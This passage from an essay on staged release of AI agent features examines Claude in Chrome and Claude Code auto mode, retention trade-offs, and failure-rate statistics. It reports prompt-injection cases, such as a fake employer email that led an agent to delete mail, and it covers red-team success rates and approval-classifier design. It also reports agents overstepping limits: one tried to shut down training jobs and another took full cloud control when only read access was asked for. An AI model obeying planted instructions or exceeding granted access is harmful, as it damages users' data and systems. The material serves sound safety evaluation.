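Failure rates are the hardest to estimate. OpenAI collects usage statistics separately from what customers write, so it can count requests without reading them, but it can't count failures that way. Suppose software checks all 10 million enterprise actions in the earlier example. If it flags half of the 100 failures and one in every 10,000 harmless actions, the developer receives about 1,050 flags, of which only 50 are actual failures.

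If the developer treats every flag as a failure, it will estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 9,500, roughly ten times the true rate of 1 in 100,000. If customers report which flags were real, the estimate falls to 1 in 200,000, half the true rate, because it leaves out the 50 failures that the software missed.

The developer couldn't rely on changes in the number of flags either. A repair that halved the failure rate would reduce the monthly total from about 1,050 to 1,025. But chance alone would typically move the total by about 32 from one month to the next, which could hide the improvement.

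Keeping every transcript would help, but a reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged actions at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding even one of the missed failures. Full transcripts are mainly useful after a complaint. Once the broker's client reports that her file went astray, engineers can search the transcripts to find the session, work out what went wrong and look for the same pattern at other firms, which they couldn't do with zero retention.

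### The case for privacy

Those transcripts would contain the client's payslips, her bank statements and the letter about her health. Telemetry is supposed to protect people like her, but keeping it puts another copy of her file on the server of a company she has never dealt with. A thief could steal that copy, or a court could order the company to hand it over. In 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect zero-retention customers because it had never held their data.

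Anthropic protected the data it kept under its June rule. By default, no employee could read a retained conversation. A small group of approved reviewers could open one under controlled conditions, such as after it was flagged, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each time they did. These controls would deter a curious employee, but they don't remove the legal problem for many customers. Banks, law firms and drug companies told Anthropic that they work under rules about who may see confidential market information, privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's staff lack the training and clearance that these customers' own staff have to review such records. Taking on another company that stores their data can also mean notifying all their customers and rewriting contracts.

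These firms had considerable influence over the solution. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security describes these customers as a self-selected group of large buyers. A small broker has similar duties to its clients but may not have the staff to review flags at all hours.

The privacy case against a blanket retention rule is strong enough that the rule may be a poor way to learn from enterprises. If a hospital refuses to use an agent because of the rule, the developer learns nothing from that hospital. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the developer might at least have a customer that can report problems. Giving up blanket retention in return seems worthwhile for misuse, but for accidents it works only if the customer does report them.

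### Other ways to learn about failures

A preview contract could require customers to tell the developer within a few days if an agent took a consequential action that nobody wanted. The report would cover the type of action, the permissions the agent had, the loss, whether the action affected an outsider and whether anybody could undo it. The broker could describe the misaddressed email without naming the client or attaching her file. The developer should promise not to punish honest reports. The reports would still miss mistakes that customers hadn't noticed.

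Customers could also share monthly totals, such as how many actions the agent took, how many their staff refused to approve, how many they reversed and how many flags turned out to be real. Refusals and reversals happen far more often than disasters, so they would give an earlier sign of trouble. In the example above, the developer would have learned from the totals that only 50 of the 1,050 flags were real. A firm might not want a supplier to know how often its staff make mistakes, but an industry group could combine firms' figures before passing them on. The largest American banks already belong to one, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, and eight of its members helped design Anthropic's system.

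A developer that needs full transcripts can look for customers who agree to share them. Anthropic studied auto mode, a Claude Code feature, using sessions that people had opted to share. Customers who agree are likely to do less sensitive work than a bank or a hospital, so the agent may fail in different ways for them.

A bank can take part without sharing real work. Anthropic lets a customer turn on data retention in one workspace and keep zero retention in the others. The bank could fill that workspace with invented clients, give two of them accountants with nearly identical names, and ask the agent to send each client's files to their accountant. The developer would get a complete record of every mistake without seeing a real person's payslips. It would learn much less about how many mistakes people catch, because employees who know the clients are invented have little reason to check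 the address.

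## Two agent features followed from preview to general release

Anthropic tested two of its agent features on invented tasks, its own staff and paying customers, and published enough detail to compare what each kind of testing found. Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude click, type and fill in forms, including on sites where the user is already signed in. Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that has a classifier approve or block most of the agent's riskier actions instead of the user. Nearly all the published figures come from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in releasing both features.

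### A browser agent for 1,000 subscribers

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic opened Claude in Chrome to 1,000 subscribers on Max, a more expensive personal plan than Pro, and started a waitlist for others. According to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company wanted volunteers who were comfortable letting Claude act for them and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked the extension from financial sites and advised users to keep it away from legal and medical information. The 1,000-subscriber cap limited N in the harm formula, and these restrictions lowered s.

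Before the launch, Anthropic had run 123 prompt injection tests covering 29 attack scenarios. Claude worked in an "autonomous mode" that skipped most approval requests. Without extra defences, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email posing as a message from the user's employer told the reader to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking. With the defences Anthropic had prepared for the launch, the success rate fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields that only the agent could see, those defences cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

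About one attack in nine still worked in the main test, which was a good reason to start with 1,000 people. Anthropic also argued that internal testing could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or how malicious content appears in practice, and it planned to train its classifiers and models on real examples from the preview.

Access then grew quickly. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) record an expansion to 10,000 Max subscribers on 16 September, the rest of the waitlist on 29 September, every Max subscriber on 24 November and all paid plans on 18 December, 114 days after the preview began. The last group included Team and Enterprise customers, whose administrators could switch the extension off or limit it to approved sites.

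Anthropic made the agent more capable at the same time. In September it let Claude keep working after the user switched tabs, and then work across several tabs at once. The notes on the two September expansions list the new abilities but no new safety results. In November Anthropic added tasks that run on a schedule. Users admitted that month had a more capable agent than the first 1,000 had tried, so Anthropic would have learned little about scheduled tasks even from a trouble-free August.

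### The November test

When Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers, it published results from a different test. An automated attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic ran it against four models, testing each with no safeguards, with the August launch safeguards and with improved safeguards. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

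| Model | No safeguards | August safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

These figures can be compared with one another because every model faced the same kind of attacker. With no safeguards, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against Sonnet 4 and 8.0% against Opus 4.5, a better model. The improved safeguards made a bigger difference, cutting the rate by roughly four-fifths for every model. People who got access in November were much safer from these attacks than those who had it in September, so for them the delay reduced harm.

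The early users didn't necessarily cause the improvement. Anthropic attributed its progress to training the model on simulated web pages with planted instructions, improving its classifiers, and having human security researchers attack the agent. It said these researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. None of this work clearly required customers, so Anthropic might have made most of the same progress by testing the extension internally for those three months.

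### General availability and a harder test

In the summer of 2026, according to Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026), the company took Claude Code's connection to the extension out of preview for customers who buy directly from Anthropic. In August it merged the extension's side panel with Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. According to *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Max and Team customers would get access first and Pro customers over the following weeks, with the extension off by default on Enterprise. Later that month Anthropic declared the extension generally available on every paid plan.

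General availability gave the agent more freedom but did not extend access to a new tier of customers, since paying customers had had the beta since December. A classifier now compares each action with what the user asked for, blocks any that don't match and lets the rest proceed without approval. Users can switch this off.

By then the original test had become too easy. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in it succeeded against the company's newest models, even with the separate safeguards switched off. Anthropic retired that test and now uses stronger attacks from professional *red-teamers*, people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Without safeguards, these attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With all the current safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded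 against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

The figures of 23.6%, 11.2%, 1.4% and zero come from three different tests, so they can't be read as a year of steady progress. An attack success rate depends on the attacks as much as on the agent. In the 2025 test, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the November safeguards. Against the hired attackers' much stronger attacks, the rate was 16.7%, even though the agent had barely changed and had the strongest safeguards available that November.

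Anthropic also ran the November test without extended reasoning, and it has since replaced the model that grades the results. Both the November test and the newest one count only attacks that the model encountered, so they exclude runs in which the agent never opens the page with the hidden instructions. The safest comparisons are between results from the same test, such as the fall from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5.

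The newest test also makes the November safeguards look worse. They had stopped more than four-fifths of the automated attacks on Opus 4.5, but they lowered the success rate of attacks devised by the hired attackers only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Anthropic opened the beta to every paid plan less than a month after publishing the result for automated attacks. Ordinary criminals may never have tried attacks as good as the hired attackers' on those customers. But the preview was also unlikely to reveal the weakness, because its users would have encountered such attacks only by chance.

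Anthropic trains its models and safeguards on a library of successful attacks, which it says come from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. Only the monitoring depends on customers. Anthropic doesn't say what share comes from each source, and neither its November nor its August announcement describes an attack that a preview user encountered. The preview may have supplied important examples, but the published evidence doesn't show that it did.

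### How people answer approval requests

Claude in Chrome's automatic approvals use the same mechanism as auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic developed auto mode because people were paying little attention to the requests they approved. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

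Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If users should refuse 3% of requests and refused exactly those, they would also approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands. But people also reject safe plans that aren't what they wanted.

Users' settings are better evidence that they avoid approval requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the approval checks switched off. For the people in those sessions, auto mode adds a check.

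### How auto mode works

Auto mode handles an action as follows:

1. A *probe*, a program that looks for planted instructions, scans what the agent reads. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning for the agent.
2. Reading files and editing those inside the project go ahead without review, since programmers can usually undo such edits.
3. A fast classifier checks most other actions and leans towards blocking them.
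4. If it objects, a slower check reasons through the same information and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring back manual approval.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect its decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which makes it harder for instructions hidden in them to influence both the agent and the classifier.

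Anthropic tested the first version of the classifier on 10,000 actions by its employees' agents, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the employee had wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. An employee who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It conceded that auto mode was arguably worse for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

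Staff use also produced two alarming examples, and auto mode stopped Claude both times. In one long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

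### From an option to the default

Anthropic released auto mode to organisations first. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview on the Team plan on 24 March, with Enterprise and API customers due to get it within days. Pro subscribers got it about eight weeks after the Team preview, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). Customers of the big cloud resellers followed in early June, and auto mode became generally available on 10 July.

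Anthropic tightened the rules during this preview. In May, it added rules that block an action regardless of any exceptions the user has set (Anthropic, 2026). In June it blocked commands that destroy unsaved work in a code repository unless the user had asked for that, and in July it blocked tampering with a session's record. Anthropic doesn't attribute any of these changes to a customer's report.

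Making auto mode the default was the bigger step, because it then applied to people who had never chosen it. Here Anthropic reversed the order of release. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for Pro, Max and Team customers who had no other mode set. Enterprise and cloud customers stayed on manual approval, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic also wanted to stop charging these customers for the classifier's work before the switch, which it did on 19 September. On 28 September, Anthropic made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan and provider, 45 days after the first group got it (Anthropic, 2026).

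Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode. In its current documentation, Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Administrators can turn auto mode off, and Anthropic can do so from its own servers. In October the company said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other apps for Pro, Max and Team customers.

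### The experiment with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic directly compared people with the classifier to justify the new default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work on code in an environment made for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

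The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers missed. The testers caught six that auto mode missed, so adding their judgement to auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who approve without reading also get through more requests, so they could make up a larger share of the testers who got that far. That could account for some of the difference, unless the vendor decided at random when each tester saw the dangerous command.

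The experiment is good evidence that people overlook dangerous commands in a long series of routine ones, and the comparison was fair because both sides received the same commands. It is weaker evidence about how programmers behave at work. The testers had no stake in the code, and many may have assumed that a test environment couldn't suffer real damage. Some practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed relaxed for that reason when they trusted a sandbox. But knowing about the evaluation should have made the testers more careful than usual.

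The commands in the experiment were also "clearly dangerous", whereas judging the nine that auto mode missed in staff sessions depended mostly on knowing what the user had meant. A programmer knows whether "clean up" included the shared copy of a project, but a classifier has to infer it. The person's advantage over the classifier should therefore be greater in real work than in the experiment, at least when the person reads the requests.

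In the earlier example of expected harm, private users caught 20% of failures and enterprise users 60%. If auto mode caught 89% for both, monthly harm would fall from $32,000 to $4,400 for the public and from $800,000 to $220,000 for enterprises. Companies' closer supervision would then no longer be an advantage, which would remove the main reason for starting with them. The calculation is optimistic because many failures don't look like dangerous commands, and auto mode could easily miss one such as an email to the wrong accountant.

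### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's evidence from customers comes from Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

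Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers real projects, where mistakes could do damage. But auto mode was still optional rather than randomly assigned, so the people who chose it may have been more experienced or done different work. Alternatively, many early adopters may have been people who would otherwise have skipped all the checks, in which case auto mode did better than the figures suggest. Manual approval also didn't mean that somebody saw every command, because many users had written rules to avoid being asked.

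The percentages also refer only to flagged sessions, so they could differ even if the rate of harm were the same in both modes. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each contained serious unrequested harm and were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those ran longer, it would be 2.4%. Anthropic hasn't published the number of sessions or the share of each kind that its systems flagged, so readers can't rule out this explanation.

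The sessions also came only from accounts that had opted in to having their data used for training and analysis. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' data without permission, so the organisations that got auto mode first may have contributed few sessions. If so, the analysis provides little evidence about those organisations.

Gusto, one of those organisations, makes payroll software and adopted auto mode because tired engineers were tempted to skip the checks altogether. It found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* presents this as a sign that the classifier was useful, but false alarms alone could produce nearly the same figure. If auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did for Anthropic's staff, a session with 25 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto would have to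 check what the agent had been trying to do to learn how many of the blocks were useful.

### What hired attackers added

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. Apollo then tested the updated version of auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

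This is the clearest case in either release of a named test leading to a specific repair, which was then checked against a new set of attacks. None of this required customers to use the feature, although Apollo started from real sessions.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even with all approval checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so nearly all of the protection came from the models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded when it ran with a similar automatic reviewer, which OpenAI updated soon afterwards. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July, a week after general availability, so its results could support the August default but not the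 July release.

Independent results are less favourable. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that the automatic checkers in several coding products, including Claude Code, missed many actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

### What the gates themselves contributed

Anthropic limited Claude in Chrome to a small number of users while it knew that the extension's defences were weak. For the first three weeks, at most 1,000 people were exposed to attacks that worked about one time in nine in Anthropic's tests. This protected everyone else, but the protection came far more from the cap on numbers than from the Max plan's price, since opening the extension to 1,000 Pro subscribers would have limited the exposure just as well.

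The gate was less useful for auto mode. Customers waiting for it could still approve actions by hand, but many turned off the checks completely. For them, a longer preview meant more weeks without checks. The excluded customers may therefore have been worse off than those Anthropic admitted, which is the opposite of what a safety gate should achieve.

Most of what Anthropic learned about attacks and missed commands didn't depend on either preview. It could have hired the red-teamers, run the automated attacker and paid the 1,053 testers before any customer had access. Data on approval habits had to come from customers, but those customers were using the old manual system, which was already available to everyone.

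Staff testing has limits that only outside use can overcome. Anthropic's 52 examples of dangerous actions came from its own employees' work, and those employees understand the agent unusually well and share one company's systems. By default, the first version of auto mode treated only the repository the agent was working in as trusted, so a company with its own storage and internal services had to specify which of them the classifier should treat as trusted. Anthropic could learn only from other companies how often administrators get these settings wrong and how many useful actions the classifier then blocks.

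Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Auto mode may not explain the difference, because keen programmers may be both more productive and quicker to try a new setting. The comparison of flagged sessions has the same flaw. Anthropic decided which customers could switch auto mode on during the preview, so it could have offered the feature to a randomly chosen half of the organisations that wanted it and compared all sessions from the two halves.

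## What a preview can show about use by the public

When a developer opens an agent feature to everyone after a preview, it expects the agent to fail about as often for millions of people it hasn't observed as it did for a small group of customers. This forecast can be wrong because the preview had too few sessions to reveal a rare failure, or because the public uses the agent differently. A longer preview with the same customers can reveal more of the rare failures, but it doesn't show how the public will use the agent.

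### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose 1,000 preview users each run five sessions a week for 12 weeks, and the agent doesn't fail in any of those 60,000 sessions. The agent may be very safe, or the users may have been lucky.

Surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has gone well so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole surgery that the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of patients. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

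The rule follows from a short calculation. If the agent fails in a share p of sessions, one session goes well with probability 1 − p. If the sessions are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about another, all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible p, set that probability at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

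p ≈ 3 / n

If a preview runs 60,000 sessions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 20,000. If the true rate were any higher, a preview would have no failures less than 5% of the time. But if the public runs 10 million sessions a day, that rate would mean 500 failures a day.

A preview this size can't rule out very rare failures. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in a million would require 3 million sessions without a failure. The same 1,000 people would need more than 11 years to run that many, while the public would run them in about seven hours.

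The count n should include only sessions in which the developer would have learned of a failure. If four-fifths of the 60,000 sessions came from customers with zero data retention who reported nothing, n is 12,000 and the bound is 1 in 4,000. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, which loosens the bound for 60,000 sessions from 1 in 20,000 to roughly 1 in 12,700.

But an upper bound is a poor forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire in a later decision. Suppose the new feature would replace an older one that fails once in 30,000 sessions. A developer that compared that rate with the new feature's upper bound of 1 in 20,000 would keep the older feature, even though the clean preview suggests the new one probably fails less often.

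They advise developers to give a candid estimate rather than a conservative one, and to combine the preview results with what they already know. If staff had seen two failures in 20,000 comparable sessions, the simplest combined estimate would be a failure rate of 2 in 80,000, which implies 250 public failures a day. Without such knowledge, the estimate depends on an arbitrary starting assumption. Assuming that all failure rates are equally likely gives about 1 in 60,000, while another standard assumption gives half that rate. A developer eager to launch could pick the lower estimate, so it should publish the upper bound beside its best estimate.

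### Similar sessions within one company

In an enterprise preview, sessions are not independent. Employees of one firm use the same software and permissions, and often give the agent the same few jobs. If it handles the firm's invoices correctly on Monday, it will probably do so on Tuesday, so the second success adds little evidence.

Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the total number of sessions, n, by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of sessions from each company and ρ (rho) measures how alike a company's sessions are. When ρ is 0, two sessions from one company are no more alike than two from different companies. When ρ is 1, all sessions from one company have the same result. If 60 companies each contribute 1,000 sessions and ρ is 0.01, the divisor is 10.99, so the 60,000 sessions give about as much information as 5,460 independent ones.

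| ρ | Equivalent independent sessions | Upper bound | Failures a day in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 5,460 | 1 in 1,800 | 5,500 |
| 0.1 | 595 | 1 in 200 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 60 | 1 in 20 | 500,000 |

This adjustment is rough because statisticians developed the divisor for averages rather than for events that never happened, and because the developer cannot measure ρ directly from a preview without failures. The developer could estimate ρ from something more common, such as how much the share of refused approvals varies between companies.

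Adding companies lowers the bound far more than adding sessions at the same companies. If 600 firms had contributed 100 sessions each, with ρ still at 0.01, the bound would be about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,800. Private subscribers also give a low bound because each contributes few sessions. A preview with 1,000 unconnected people running 60 sessions each would have a bound of about 1 in 2,900, even if each person's sessions were ten times as alike as those within a company.

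### When to expand and when to stop

A developer can expand from 1,000 users to everyone in stages. If it accepts an upper bound of one failure in 20,000 sessions, it can admit 10,000 people, whose 50,000 sessions a week should cause no more than two or three failures a week on average. Ten weeks without a failure in that group would lower the bound to about 1 in 167,000, before any allowance for similar sessions.

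It is dangerous for the developer to decide when to expand access after looking at the results. Suppose the true failure rate is an unacceptable 1 in 10,000, and preview users run 5,000 sessions a week. About 61% of weeks will have no failures. A developer that expands access after the first week without a failure has a 98% chance of expanding within four weeks.

A *stopping rule* prevents this by fixing in advance which results will lead to expansion and which will end the preview. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, lets an inspector check the results after every item without raising the risk of error. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one. Each session without a failure counts slightly in favour of the acceptable rate, and each failure counts heavily in favour of the unacceptable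 one. The test ends when the evidence for either rate is strong enough.

The table uses Wald's method with an acceptable rate of 1 in 100,000, an unacceptable rate of 1 in 10,000, and about a 5% risk of a mistake in either direction.

| Failures so far | End the preview if they all came within | Expand once total sessions reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not apply | 32,700 |
| 1 | Does not apply | 58,300 |
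| 2 | 18,500 sessions | 83,900 |
| 3 | 44,000 sessions | 109,500 |

This preview's stopping rule never ends it after just one failure, because even a good agent fails occasionally. Continuing after a severe failure would be reckless, so a developer needs a separate rule that halts the preview at once after a single severe failure, such as the deletion of a live database.

The counts must also restart when the feature changes substantially, as Claude in Chrome did during its preview. Some losses take weeks to appear, so a session should not count as clean until its user has had time to notice a problem. With enterprise customers, the developer should count equivalent independent sessions. At a ρ of 0.01, reaching the same count would take about 11 times as many real sessions.

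### How enterprise and public use differ

A stopping rule protects against a lucky result, but an agent that passes it with enterprise customers can still fail often for the public, whose tasks are very different. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI in the Enterprise* that 82% to 89% of the use of Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat is for work. They compare this with 27% for ChatGPT, from an earlier OpenAI study. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated 202,590 conversations. Most use was personal in all four countries, and coursework was about as common as work. People asked about their health, their religion and ways to earn money online.

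Those studies are mostly about conversation. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of its coding and work agent Codex, provides the best comparison for agents. In the four weeks to mid-June 2026, 17.3% of active users on business plans used Codex, compared with fewer than 1% of those on personal plans. OpenAI has since released ChatGPT Work and dots to individual subscribers, so the gap has probably narrowed. People who use agents now may have little in common with the few on personal plans who sought out Codex in June.

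Public use can also change during a preview. In December 2025, 2.1% of personal Codex users gave it at least one task that a classifier estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more, and by May 25.6% did. A developer that ran a preview between those months would have started by forecasting the risks of much smaller jobs than people were delegating by the end.

Business customers are quite a good guide to the public on another measure, the number of agents people run at once. Johnston and colleagues counted how many Codex agents people ran at once during one week in June. About two-thirds of both business and personal users never ran more than one, compared with only 10.7% of OpenAI's own staff. More than a quarter of the staff ran five or more at some point. A developer that tested only on its employees would learn mostly about people who supervise several agents at once.

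A preview for established customers will also include few of the beginners who arrive later, and beginners may get worse results. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users in the March edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, its recurring study of how people use Claude. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude, and about 3 points more likely when both groups were doing the same narrow task. They may have learned from practice, or people who had poor results may have stopped using Claude.

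Early enterprise customers also differ from other companies. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *How Organizations Use AI* that American public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise had a median of 2,934 employees, against 424 at those without it. Neither figure helps much in predicting what will happen at a mortgage broker with ten staff. At the customer companies, early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active colleague, while executives sent fewer. Messages aren't agent actions, but a bank that chooses software cautiously may still find that its most cautious employees aren't the ones who use it most.

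Supervision depends on the product as well as the customer. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) found that when people used Claude to write blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. In March, Anthropic found that work sent by businesses through its API needed a person much less often than work in its consumer product. A company's automated agent could therefore receive less supervision than a private person's, which is the opposite of what people usually assume when they argue for starting with companies.

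Research on usage has mostly covered tasks, so we can only infer how permissions, websites and attackers differ between a preview and public use. An administrator can limit a company's agent to a list of approved sites, while a private user's agent may visit any shop or forum it finds in a search. The private user's agent can reach fewer people's records, but these may include its owner's bank account and the only copies of family photographs. Attackers also have more to gain once millions of people use the agent on the open web.

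Each study also covers only some accounts, which limits any comparison between them.

| Study | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and colleagues | M365 Copilot Chat, free and paid | Schools and universities, data kept under Microsoft's EU rules, and Copilot's work directly inside documents and emails |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | Volunteers in four countries | People who would not donate their conversations |
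| Johnston and colleagues | Codex on personal and business plans, and OpenAI's staff | Task length for business customers, and for personal users who don't allow training |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT Enterprise | Personal accounts, the API and the smaller business plan |
| Anthropic, June edition | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code and Anthropic's own API | API use through cloud resellers |

Anthropic also publishes those results by product rather than by customer plan, so they don't show how a company's staff differ from private subscribers using the same product. In these results, the personal share of chat and Cowork conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends, when people turn to subjects such as medical questions and investment advice.

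### Adjusting for a different mix of uses

If a developer knows how public use will differ from use in the preview, it can correct its forecast by *reweighting*. It measures the failure rate for each kind of session in the preview, multiplies each rate by that kind's expected share of public sessions, and adds the results.

Suppose an agent fails in 1 in 100,000 sessions on approved websites and 2 in 10,000 on the open web. Enterprise customers keep 95% of their sessions on approved sites, while the public does so for only 40%. The overall failure rates are:

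- Enterprise: (0.95 × 0.001%) + (0.05 × 0.02%) = 0.00195%
- Public: (0.40 × 0.001%) + (0.60 × 0.02%) = 0.0124%

The public failure rate is more than six times the preview rate, although the agent is equally reliable for both groups on any given kind of site. In 10 million sessions, it would fail 1,240 times for the public, compared with 195 times for preview customers.

Reweighting relies most on the kinds of session that are rarest in the preview. Only 3,000 of the preview's 60,000 sessions would be on the open web. At the failure rate in the example, the developer would expect 0.6 failures in those sessions and have a 55% chance of seeing none. If it saw none, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the open-web failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The public would run 6 million open-web sessions a day, so that bound would allow up to 6,000 failures a day.

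The method also depends on two conditions that *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) sets out for trials of social and economic programmes. Every kind of case in the wider population must have some chance of appearing in the trial (*external overlap*). Within each kind, the size of the effect must not be related to whether a case is in the trial (*external unconfoundedness*). For an agent, the second condition means that a shopping session in the preview must be as likely to fail as one among the public.

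A group that is absent from the preview breaks the overlap condition. If no customer used the agent to manage an elderly parent's bank account, the developer has no failure rate to reweight for that use. Unmeasured differences between people break the other condition. Two people may visit the same shop with the same permissions, but only one reads the approval request, and the developer's records might not show this difference. Attackers who arrive only after a wide release are even harder to allow for, because they change the failure rate on the same website after the preview has ended.

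The developer also needs to know the public's mix of uses, and it can't safely take those figures from another product. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) classified the requests in 4,782 sessions from software engineers using JetBrains programming tools, then applied the same method to three public collections of coding sessions. The kinds of request and their order differed visibly across all four. If programmers' requests vary that much between coding tools, figures from a chatbot are unlikely to describe how people will use a shopping agent.

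Outsiders can rarely check a developer's reweighting. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data on real use, and that public datasets lean towards casual conversations. Anthropic has let three outside research groups design studies of its data, but collected the data itself. A similar arrangement during a preview would let researchers ask which public uses the preview had missed.

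### When early sites mislead

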